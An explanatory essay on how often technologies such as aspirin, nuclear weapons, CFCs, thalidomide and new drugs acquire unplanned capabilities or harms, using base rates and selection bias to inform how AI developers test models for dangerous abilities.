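# How often technologies acquire unplanned capabilities, and what that implies for AI forecasting

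## What is an unplanned capability, and how could one count them?

An unplanned capability is something a technology can do that its makers did not set out to give it. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899 as a painkiller, and for most of the following century doctors gave it only for pain and fever. It also makes platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, less sticky, so it is now a common emergency treatment for heart attacks. Smith, Elwood and colleagues (2014), in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, recall that its early sellers promised only that it did not harm the heart.

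Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and have to decide beforehand how often to test and which results should prompt action. A sensible decision depends on how often models turn out to have unplanned abilities and how much warning there is. Some writers look to history for guidance. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that people sometimes use nuclear weapons as an analogy for rapid progress in AI. But the atomic bomb and aspirin are examples of different things, and counting them together would be of little use.

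### Aimed at, forecast, abrupt

For any capability, we can ask whether its makers intended it, whether anyone forecast it, and whether it appeared suddenly. If the answer to one is yes, we still know little about the others.

The makers of the atomic bomb set out to build it. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on how to make one. They predicted that it would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, calls the energy figure very conservative, and the first bombs released roughly 20 times as much. They also thought that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough, but the modern figure is about 46 kilograms. They were right about the kind of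 weapon and what it would do to a city, but far off on two of the quantities. Anyone who scores forecasts therefore has to say whether they are scoring the kind of technology, its effects or the quantities.

The atomic bomb was abrupt even though it was planned and forecast. Grace writes that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent. The research group AI Impacts measures such a jump, or discontinuity, by the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years for explosive power per kilogram. The price data are thin, but they show no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for each ton of TNT it equalled, or $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the whole wartime programme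 over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, not counting the casing and other parts needed to make a bomb. Abruptness depends on the measure, so a claim of abruptness can be checked only if it states which measure it uses.

Aspirin's use against heart attacks was unplanned and developed gradually. Laurence Craven, an American general practitioner, had noticed bleeding after dental work in people who took aspirin for the pain, and in 1950 he advised some 8,000 friends and patients to take it daily. He did not know that aspirin affects platelets, which John O'Brien, a haematologist in Portsmouth, showed in 1968. The first randomised trial, with 303 surgical patients, found no benefit against clots in the veins. In 1974 Peter Elwood and Archie Cochrane published a trial in people who had survived a heart attack. Aspirin reduced deaths from vascular disease by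 a quarter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence became strong in 1980, when Richard Peto pooled six trials. According to *Historical perspective of aspirin*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for heart attacks in 1985, 86 years after it went on sale and 35 years after Craven gave his advice. Aspirin had been acting on platelets all along, but it took decades for anyone to find out. A capability can therefore have two dates, one when it begins to exist and one when somebody learns of it.

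An unplanned capability can still be foreseen. Andrews (2024), in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a painkiller that makes patients drowsy. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. A recent case in AI looks similar. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks; the model's skill in them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But the British government's AI Security Institute had been tracking the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, with increasingly difficult tests, and it rated Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

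Andrews's list of classes of consequence omits the opposite combination, a result that was aimed at but not forecast. The omission makes sense as long as the same person intends and anticipates the result. With capabilities, these are often different people, and forecasts come with dates. A laboratory may achieve a result it aimed at but outside forecasters thought very unlikely that year. Such a result is a surprise, meaning an outcome that had a low probability according to a stated forecast or the trend before it.

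A developer who worries that an ability will arrive abruptly can test often and leave a wide safety margin, even when everybody expects the ability. Frequent testing helps much less with an unplanned ability, because there may be no test for it.

### Properties, uses and social consequences

The word "capability" needs a boundary too. Aspirin's action on platelets is a property its makers did not know about. Giving the drug to heart patients is a new use, and a fairly obvious one once the property is known, though Craven inferred it earlier from the bleeding alone. One might also count the effect on village life. Tom Smith, a general practitioner in south-west Scotland, remembers nine widows for every widower among his patients over 70 in the late 1960s and early 1970s. By 2013 the ratio was close to one to one. Smith does not credit aspirin with all of the change, since the share of smokers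 had fallen from over 70 per cent to less than a quarter.

Newly found properties and new uses of known properties both count as unplanned capabilities. Wider social consequences do not, however large, because they also depend on how many people adopt the technology and what else changes at the same time. Traffic jams, for example, are not a capability of the car. Similarly, a model's ability to write working attack code is a capability, but its effect on programmers' wages is not.

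### What a base rate needs

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group of comparable cases. *Lesson 1*, an introductory epidemiology course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teaches students to define a case, count the cases, divide by the size of the population, and only then compare. Dividing by population size can reverse a conclusion. Pennsylvania had over twelve times as many births as Delaware in 2003, but Delaware had the higher birth rate, at 13.8 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, compared with 11.4 in Pennsylvania.

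Anyone counting unplanned capabilities has to choose a reference class, the group of things in which to count them. Aspirin belongs among painkillers, drugs, chemicals first sold in the 1890s and technologies in general, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in each. With AI, it is also unclear how to count the denominator, the number of things in the group that could have shown an unplanned capability. If a developer releases five versions of a model and all five share an unplanned ability, that could count as one case in one or five in five.

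The length of time a study covers matters at least as much. A study that followed aspirin for twenty years from 1899 would have recorded no new use for it. Any count that includes recent products runs low because people have had little time to find unplanned capabilities in them. Counts of older products also miss any capabilities that nobody has found yet.

The remaining choice is the rule for what counts. The CDC course distinguishes loose case definitions from strict ones. Health officials may accept any sudden, widespread rash as a suspected case of rubella, which catches nearly every true case along with some measles and drug allergies. An investigator looking for the source of a salmonella outbreak requires laboratory confirmation, even though this misses some cases. A loose rule for unplanned capabilities might accept every use that was absent from the original label. A strict one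 would require evidence of what the makers intended from a document written before the release, such as a patent or a project plan. Judging whether a capability was forecast requires a dated statement, and judging whether it appeared abruptly requires a series of measurements, so a case may have the evidence for one question but not for another. Researchers who count exaptation, the use of an existing artefact for a function its makers did not develop it for, face all of these choices.

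Most people judge the rate from famous accidents, and an invented example shows how far off that can be. Suppose 1,000 products come on the market in the same year and somebody follows all of them for twenty years. Forty turn out to have at least one unplanned capability, a rate of 4 per cent. A historian estimates the rate from books instead. Accidental discoveries make good stories, so the books cover 30 of those 40 products but only 30 of the 960 that did just what their makers built them to do. The historian finds 60 products, half of them with an unplanned capability, and estimates a rate of 50 per cent, even though everything in the books is true.

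This is selection bias, and its size follows a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that a product with an unplanned capability gets into the collection, and *q* the chance that an ordinary product does. Then

odds in the collection = true odds × *p*/*q*.

The true odds here are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. With *p* = 30/40 and *q* = 30/960, the ratio *p*/*q* is 24. Multiplying the true odds by this ratio gives the odds in the collection, which are even. Reading more books of the same sort does not help, because the ratio stays the same. In a list that contains only accidents, *q* is zero, so we cannot infer a rate from it.

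Even with complete data, there is more than one answer. Suppose the 40 products have 60 unplanned capabilities in total, each found once and each leading to one use, and the 1,000 products together serve 10,000 distinct uses.

| Unit of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per product, over twenty years | 40 of 1,000 products | 4% have at least one |
| Per product per year | 60 in 20,000 product-years | 0.003 |
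| Per calendar year, all products | 60 in 20 years | 3 a year |
| Per use | 60 of 10,000 uses | 0.6% |

All of these are correct. Somebody who watches the whole market sees a new unplanned capability every four months on average, while the maker of a single product will most likely never see one. A government that monitors every AI model is like the market watcher, and a company with one model is closer to the single-product maker, so the two could reasonably disagree about how common unplanned capabilities are while looking at the same record.

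### How developers make a language model

The way developers build language models, the AI systems that produce text, makes them a hard case for any rule about what is unplanned.

A language model is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The model learns from examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and nobody writes instructions for the tasks it will do. Developers first gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of this text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with what actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. This process repeats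 for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs (answers that people prefer, or correct mathematics) and penalises bad ones.

"Scale" covers the number of weights, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) compares BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, with PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion. The training text grew from about 3.3 billion words and word pieces to 780 billion. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT got 70.1 per cent right and PaLM 95.7 per cent. Because model size and training data both grew, the comparison can't show which contributed more to the improvement. Bengio and colleagues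 report that gains now come increasingly from sources other than scale, namely post-training and extra computation while the model is in use.

RTE is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers give different models the same test. Benchmark scores can be misleading. Rogers and Luccioni warn that test questions often turn up in the training text, and may have done so for PaLM. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A benchmark also covers only what its designers thought to test.

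In pre-training, the developer specifies a training objective, which is to minimize the error in predicting the next word. The developer doesn't list the abilities the model should acquire, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Predicting recipes, proofs, court judgments and records of chess games takes very different knowledge, but getting better at any of them reduces the same error. Rogers and Luccioni point out that ChatGPT's plausible-looking (and often illegal) chess moves are to be expected, given how many chess games are on the web. Its developers presumably did not set out to build a chess player. Post-training is more deliberate, since developers choose data and rewards to improve coding or mathematics.

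An ability can be counted as unplanned if the developer did not choose data, rewards or targets to produce it. By that standard, the coding skill of current models is planned. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, and Rogers and Luccioni quote a description of this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". By that description it was both unplanned and unforeseen, but it may or may not have been abrupt. Under a looser rule, every ability the developer did not name in advance would be unplanned, including most of what a model learns in pre-training. Rogers and Luccioni examine a much stricter rule, under which an ability qualifies only if nothing in the training data could have taught it, and they know of no evidence that any model has such an ability. That rule is also hard to apply, because companies keep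 their data secret and, even with open data, researchers have no method for tracing an output back to the text behind it. The usual label for unplanned abilities, "emergent", is ambiguous, because some researchers use it for abilities that nobody trained for, while Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, use it for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

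## Which technologies did things their makers had not planned?

Older technologies are easier to judge than language models because their makers usually had a definite purpose and often wrote it down. Their unplanned capabilities emerged in three main ways. Some appeared when people used a known material or device in a new setting, and others because the makers had relied on a calculation or test that left out a process. In the remaining cases, users found a function that the makers had overlooked or thought unimportant.

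### Known materials in new settings

Nineteenth-century gasworks heated coal to make gas for lighting, which left a noxious residue called coal tar. *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation* (Andriani and Kaminska, 2020) traces the inventions that came from coal tar over about a hundred years. The first was a dye. In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old student, was trying to make quinine, then the only effective remedy for malaria, from a coal tar chemical called aniline, but got a strongly purple substance instead. Chemists at the time came across new colours almost every week and ignored them. Perkin painted and took photographs, which is probably why he paid attention. A test on silk, perhaps itself an accident, showed that the colour withstood light and washing. He gave up his academic career to found the first company to make artificial dyes on an industrial scale,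 and within two decades hundreds of companies had produced more than 2,000 artificial dyes.

Perkin later wrote that he had not been trying to make a dye when he made the discovery. Nobody could have forecast it from theory either, since chemists then knew very little about what gives a substance its colour. Andriani and Kaminska count the case as exaptation, but a stricter rule would leave it out because the dye was a new substance and only the aniline was old.

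Historians disagree about what the inventors had in mind with other coal tar products. The usual account of antiseptic surgery is that Joseph Lister read Louis Pasteur's papers in 1865 and then thought of using carbolic acid, which chemists had known since 1834. Andriani and Kaminska obtained Lister's ward notebooks, some of which historians had presumed missing, and found that he had begun experimenting in 1864. Historians also disagree about chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug. Some believe that the French surgeon Henri Laborit was looking for a psychiatric drug from the start, but most think he was after something else. The internal notes of Rhône-Poulenc, the company that supplied him, contain no mention of psychiatric use. That is good evidence of the company's intentions and weaker evidence of Laborit's, though his autobiography and an American inquiry into the discovery also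 suggest that he was not looking for a psychiatric drug. Without notebooks and company files, researchers counting unplanned capabilities could easily misclassify both cases.

A technology can move to a new setting without gaining a new function. The Global Positioning System (GPS) first guided bombs and later guided cars, which is the same function for different customers. But GPS can also serve new functions. Volcanic ash changes how the satellites' signal passes through the air, so the signal can be used to detect ash, and financial traders use the system's atomic clocks to time their deals. According to Andriani and Kaminska, people can search deliberately for new uses of a known function, for instance by analogy, but they cannot search that way for a function that nobody has yet seen.

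### A process missing from the calculation

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), more than any other American nuclear explosion. The predicted yield was 5 megatons according to Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and 6 to 7 according to *66 years ago* by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device. The explosion was therefore two to three times as large as predicted.

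The error concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. Natural lithium has two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, which differ only in their number of neutrons. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers relied on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, so they removed much of it beforehand. But the very fast neutrons in a thermonuclear explosion also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and a neutron that can react again. Ord writes that the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The mistake gave the designers a cheaper fuel, and lithium-7 later became the standard main ingredient of American thermonuclear bombs.

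The size of the explosion was less of a surprise than people usually say. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave an upper limit as high as the actual yield, describing it as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The rule throughout the test series was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered in December 1953 that aircraft keep a distance based on his own guess of a maximum above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this wide margin may have saved lives, although nobody had identified the process that made it necessary. They attribute the order to Ogle's sense of how uncertain the device was, and nothing in their account suggests that he suspected lithium-7.

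Nobody had such a margin against fallout from Bravo, which reached inhabited atolls within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, though many accounts blame the miscalculation. They say the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield. The cloud from Castle Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, rose to about 29 kilometres and was 72 kilometres wide within ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's. Bravo also stood on a coral reef, because the scientists needed fixed instruments around it, so it threw up more of the heavy particles that fall back quickly. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the miscalculation made the disaster worse but did not cause it. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the US defence agency that published their history,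 so both had an institutional interest, but the comparison with Union rests on measurements.

The unplanned effect of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) took far longer to discover. The Frigidaire division of General Motors began work on them in 1928 and had patents by 1930. It wanted refrigerants that would not burn or react with anything, and CFCs met that aim. Scientists confirmed in 1931 that the stratosphere has an ozone layer, and by 1934 they knew that it shields life from ultraviolet light. Large-scale production of CFCs grew rapidly in the late 1930s. By 1971 researchers were finding the gases everywhere in the open air, and a year later nineteen companies formed a panel to study their ecology. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs destroy ozone in 1974, 44 years after the patents. An international treaty to phase out the worst of them followed in 1987. The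 dates after 1930 are from Andrews.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything near the ground, but this also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The makers were right about how a refrigerator would behave, but they left out what happens to the gas after it escapes, and nobody was measuring that.

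Thalidomide shows that testing may not fill such a gap. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in 1957 as a sedative with fewer side effects than its rivals. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused malformations in thousands of children. Animal tests had not revealed this danger. According to Andrews, the company ignored early reports from local doctors, who had few ways of learning that colleagues were seeing the same thing. Most countries had taken the drug off the market by 1961, though doctors have since used it to treat leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow. In the United States it never went on sale as a sedative. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the application, found the data unsatisfactory, and delayed approval until the applicant gave up. The reviewers could keep the drug off the market without foreseeing malformations,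 by refusing to treat weak data as proof of safety.

### Functions that users found

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 to record dictation. The following year he published a list of ten possible uses, apparently in order of importance, with dictation first and music fourth. Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman (2002) recount in *The Economic Implications of Exaptation* that he marketed it to offices for ten years, and declared in the early 1880s that it had no commercial value. Other entrepreneurs then built it into a coin-operated machine that played popular music. This early jukebox caught on at funfairs and seaside resorts and became the phonograph's first major use.

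Edison's own list of uses for the phonograph included music, so Dew and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody could have predicted how it came to be used. He foresaw the function but misjudged who would pay for it and where. By a strict standard, the phonograph therefore had no unplanned capability here, though a forecast of its most important use would have been wrong. Dew and colleagues also describe a laboratory in Washington State where James Russell designed an optical disc in the late 1960s to replace vinyl records, which wore out. Some of his coworkers had large amounts of experimental data and saw that the disc could store that too. They already needed storage and worked in the same building as Russell, so the second use came within about a decade.

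Small drones went from military to civilian use and back. In 1935 De Havilland, a British aircraft maker, supplied a radio-controlled aeroplane for target practice. A civilian industry grew up after 2006, when the United States first allowed non-military drones into its airspace, and it sold cheap machines to wedding photographers, estate agents and farmers. In 2022 Ukraine used commercial drones successfully against the Russian invasion. Andrews notes that many military strategists had still treated military and civilian drones as different things and rated them by payload and speed, as they would an aircraft, which made cheap drones look unimpressive. Other people had asked well before the invasion whether inexpensive drones would make wars easier to start. So the civilian manufacturers had not planned the military use, but some outsiders had foreseen it.

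Dew and colleagues offer a general reason why makers miss such things. A maker chooses a technology for a few of its effects, but it has many others, and which of them are useful depends on the situation. In their example, vitrification seals radioactive waste in glass at extremely high temperatures. The heat also kills most germs, which was irrelevant to the engineers but makes the process suitable for hospital waste. Nobody can list all future situations, so any list of uses will be incomplete. But the missing uses aren't necessarily the important ones, and Edison's list included the most important use.

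### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs did look for a process they might have overlooked. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe what followed. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton, and they agreed that only experiments could settle it. Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low. But by the first test, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

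Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in a secret report in 1946. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, cautions that it may not be exactly the reasoning the physicists had relied on before the test. It compares two rates. The first is the rate at which fusion produces energy. The most favourable reaction turns two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and helium and releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times as much as a chemical reaction. To estimate how often it would happen, they took the physical size of the nuclei as the target and multiplied by the chance that two nuclei get through the electrical repulsion between them. They also tried a harsher version in which the repulsion made no difference. The second rate is that at which the hot gas loses energy. Its electrons give off X-rays, and since air is transparent to these,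 the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. The fire can spread only if the "safety factor",

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production,

falls below 1. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, although it shrank as the temperature rose.

The calculation turned out to be right. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were wanted. Fusion proved even less likely than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb without igniting the atmosphere. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated in 1979 that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium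 as it does.

Ord doubts that the scientists managed the risk successfully, because secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work and they had a motive to believe that the bomb was safe to test. He also points to the Castle Bravo test, where American weapon scientists made a serious error in a similar calculation, even though they had spent much longer on it and knew more about it. He thinks the chance of a major error should be below 1 per cent when the outcome could be the end of humanity, and Bravo makes it hard to believe that the chance was that low.

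A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound, *e* the chance that it contains a serious error, and *d* the chance of disaster if it does. Then

chance of disaster = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the calculation puts the risk (*r*) at one in a million, that one such calculation in a hundred is badly wrong (*e*), and that a wrong one hides a disaster one time in a thousand. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Calculating *r* more precisely would hardly change the total risk. A second team working independently, one of Ord's suggestions, could lower *e*.

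However, the comparison with Bravo is somewhat unfair to the ignition calculation. Bravo's designers wanted to estimate the most likely yield, so an error in either direction would count against them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted only to know whether the danger was real, and where they lacked data they chose assumptions that exaggerated it. This protects against wrong numbers but not against leaving a process out of the calculation, which is what went wrong at Bikini. They knew this, and near the end of their report they conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself" and called for further work.

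The physicists who had asked whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air missed a smaller, worldwide effect. Wiescher and Langanke point out that a nuclear explosion releases huge numbers of neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Weapons tests doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 in the 1960s, and scientists now use the peak for dating. The reaction had no bearing on whether the air would burn, and the physicists were right that it would not.

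### Why the cases give no rate

The time between first use and discovery ranged from moments to decades. Bravo's designers learned of their error at once because they had set up instruments to measure the yield. Thalidomide's harm took about four years to discover because the affected patients were spread among doctors who did not compare cases. The damage from CFCs took decades to discover because it occurred in the stratosphere, far from the refrigerators that used them. These delays seem to depend less on the size of the effect than on whether anyone who could recognise it was looking in the right place.

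All these cases are well known because somebody was surprised or feared a catastrophe, so selection bias means they cannot be used to estimate how common such surprises are. Selection also limits a systematic study by Andriani and Kaminska, who examined eight radical innovations from coal tar and found that about half arose through exaptation. They chose coal tar because several of its discoveries did not fit existing theories, and they looked only at major successes in medicine and pharmaceuticals. Those choices suited their aim of learning how exaptation works, but they also mean that the proportion cannot be generalized to all inventions.

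Operation Castle would be a better place to start counting, because the list of tests is complete. The Americans fired six devices in the spring of 1954, and each measured yield could be compared with the range its designers had stated beforehand. Bravo would be the most famous surprise of the series if yields were judged against the most probable value, but it would not count if a surprise had to exceed the stated maximum. The resulting rate would apply to little beyond early thermonuclear weapons, because the six devices were related and were built by two laboratories within a few years of each other.

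## How often do products show new uses or unforeseen harms after release?

Most studies that count new uses or harms within a defined group of products are about drugs, because drug regulators keep long, complete lists of approved medicines. Each new medicine has an approval date and an official statement of what it is for, and doctors, companies and officials record what they learn about it later.

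### New uses of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses. The company may advertise it only for those uses, but doctors may prescribe it for anything else they think it will help. This off-label use makes up about 21 per cent of American prescriptions.

*Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) used DrugDex, a commercial reference work that lists approved and off-label uses, to count the uses of the 83 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1998 to 2000. By 2013 the drugs had 151 original uses and 430 later ones, excluding those that DrugDex rates as ineffective. The paper classed 179 of the later uses, or 42 per cent, as exaptive.

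The researchers first used a standard classification of diseases to measure how far each new use lay from the original one. The classification has 17 general classes, such as diseases of the nervous system, which divide into sub-classes and then into single diseases. The distance between two uses is large if they fall in different general classes, intermediate if they share a class but not a sub-class, and short if they share both. For example, tolcapone treats Parkinson's disease, which is a disease of the nervous system, but doctors also give it for depression, which is a mental disorder, so the distance is large. Where a use matched several disease codes, the researchers took the shortest distance. They counted uses at a large or intermediate distance as exaptive, which gave 224 uses, or 52 per cent.

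The tree can mislead. For example, a drug that relieves cancer pain may appear under tumours, as if it treated the cancer itself. Two coders therefore also examined each pair of uses, considering how the drug works in the body and the history of its use. Where they disagreed, they did further research until they reached a consensus. The study does not report how often they disagreed at first. The coders confirmed 71 per cent of the large jumps but only 19 per cent of the intermediate ones, and they added 20 uses that were a short distance away on the tree. The 42 per cent figure is based on the coders' decisions. The share would be 38 per cent if a use had to pass both the tree test and the coders' review, and 57 per cent if passing either were enough.

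Neither test measures what the makers intended. Andriani and colleagues define exaptation by whether a drug entered a different market, because intentions are hard to establish. They did check for foreseen uses, and counted 26 cases as non-exaptive because a publication had linked the drug to the disease before the drug went on sale. They also searched the companies' patents, which made little difference. A company could still have known about a use and published nothing, so 42 per cent only approximates the share of new uses that were unplanned.

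It is also a share of new uses, not of drugs. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had no exaptive uses and 37 (45 per cent) had at least one. The average was 2.2 per drug, but thalidomide alone had 45, a quarter of the total. The FDA approved thalidomide only in 1998, but it had gone on sale in Germany as a sedative some forty years earlier, and the researchers measured distance from that first use. There had therefore been decades longer for new uses to be found than for most of the other drugs. Without thalidomide, the average falls to 1.6, and the exaptive share of new uses could be as low as 35 per cent.

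Most new uses came early. The 1998 drugs had only 20 per cent more known new uses in 2013 than in 2003, and the exaptive share had hardly changed. But the count begins when a drug goes on sale, so it leaves out functions that a company discovers during development. Pfizer developed Viagra for high blood pressure, but treating erectile dysfunction does not count as a new use because the FDA first approved the drug for that purpose.

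The researchers rated only 4.6 per cent of the new uses, or about 20, as radical, meaning that they treated diseases for which there had been no treatment or only a poor one. About 95 per cent of the radical uses were exaptive, and seven of them were uses of thalidomide. None was close to the drug's original use.

Practising clinicians discovered most of the new uses. DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel studied the 29 drugs of 1998 over their first five years on the market and traced the first report of each of 143 new uses. Clinicians had discovered 82 of them (57 per cent) without involvement from company or university researchers.

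### New uses outside medicine

Few other industries have an official list of what each product is for. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* therefore draws on IKEAHackers.net, a website where people describe how they have modified IKEA furniture. Shortening a Frosta stool for a child counts as adapting it, because it is still a stool, while turning it into a swing, a clothes rack or part of a bicycle gives it a new function. Of more than 3,000 modifications, nearly half gave the product a new function. The share was 55 per cent when people started with a problem and looked for a product to solve it, and 42 per cent when they started with a product and looked for something to do with it.

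This does not show how often people turn stools into swings, because people who use their stools only as seats do not write to the website. People who only repaint them may not write either, which would raise the exaptive share. Any count that starts from modifications rather than products has the same selection problem. Researchers can still compare groups within such a count. Riggs and von Hippel (1994), cited in *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, compared manufacturers with users across 64 modifications of scientific instruments. Fewer than 10 per cent of the manufacturers' modifications added a new function, against half of the users'. That fits the finding that clinicians discovered most of the new uses of drugs.

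Patent data cover far more cases but provide weaker evidence. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and the patent office sorts them into technology classes. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, calculate what proportion of the later patents citing an invention belong to other classes. They treat a high proportion as a sign that the invention gained functions its inventor had not foreseen.

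He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, work in the other direction, comparing each of 3.4 million US patents from 1980 to 2010 with the earlier ones it cites. For every pair they calculate

exaptation value = similarity of content × distance between fields.

A language-processing model converts the two abstracts into lists of numbers, which are used to calculate their similarity. Official classification codes give the distance between their fields. The score is the similarity multiplied by the distance, so a pair with a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.9 would score 0.72, which indicates much the same technology in a very different field. The paper's standard example is the microwave oven, which came from the magnetron, a component of radar sets, after the engineer Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted the candy in his pocket.

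The average of patents' highest scores rose over the three decades, by 28 per cent in computing and communications and by 39 per cent in mechanical technology. Part of the rise could be an artefact, because patents may have come to cite more predecessors, and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. He and colleagues also chose to leave chance out of their measure, so an inventor who deliberately borrows a method from another field scores as highly as one who finds it by accident. Patent measures can show whether technology is moving between fields more than it used to, but not what share of inventions turned out to do something unplanned.

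### Harms discovered after approval

The evidence on harms is better. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), and public safety communications from the FDA. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had had at least one of these events. An estimated 30.8 per cent had one within ten years, with a margin of error from 25.1 to 37.5. Half of the affected drugs had their first event within 4.2 years.

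There were 123 events, or roughly one for every 21 years a drug spent on the market, and only three were withdrawals. In Canada, according to *How safe are new drugs?*, companies withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 (4.2 per cent), 19 of them clearly for safety reasons. So serious discoveries about a drug after its approval are fairly common but rarely end its use.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018. Over a median of 6.7 years, about 69 per cent of them had a safety-related change to the label. A smaller share, 14.5 per cent, had a serious safety event, defined as a new or strengthened boxed warning or a suspension of sales. Most of the drugs in this smaller group already had a boxed warning, which the FDA strengthened. Eight drugs,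 about 4 per cent of all those covered, received their first.

The recorded rate also depends on which regulator is monitoring the products. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 185 new medicines that the European regulator approved from 2001 to 2010. By April 2013, 53 (29 per cent) had prompted a safety letter to health professionals, or been withdrawn, in at least one of four countries. The French regulator had issued a letter for 50 medicines and the Spanish regulator for 21. It seems unlikely that less than half as many medicines harmed patients in Spain as in France, though differences in which medicines were on sale may explain some of the gap.

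Many of these events were not surprises. The strengthened warnings on drugs for rare diseases concerned dangers that doctors already knew about. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* separates warnings about known dangers from those about new ones for monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs that bind to specific targets in the body. The antibodies gained 19 boxed warnings in 562 drug-years, a rate of 3.4 per cent a year. In 14 of the 19 cases, the label already carried a milder warning about the same danger, with a median lead time of 3.6 years. The other five had no earlier milder warning, and boxed warnings of this kind appeared at a rate of 0.9 per cent a year.

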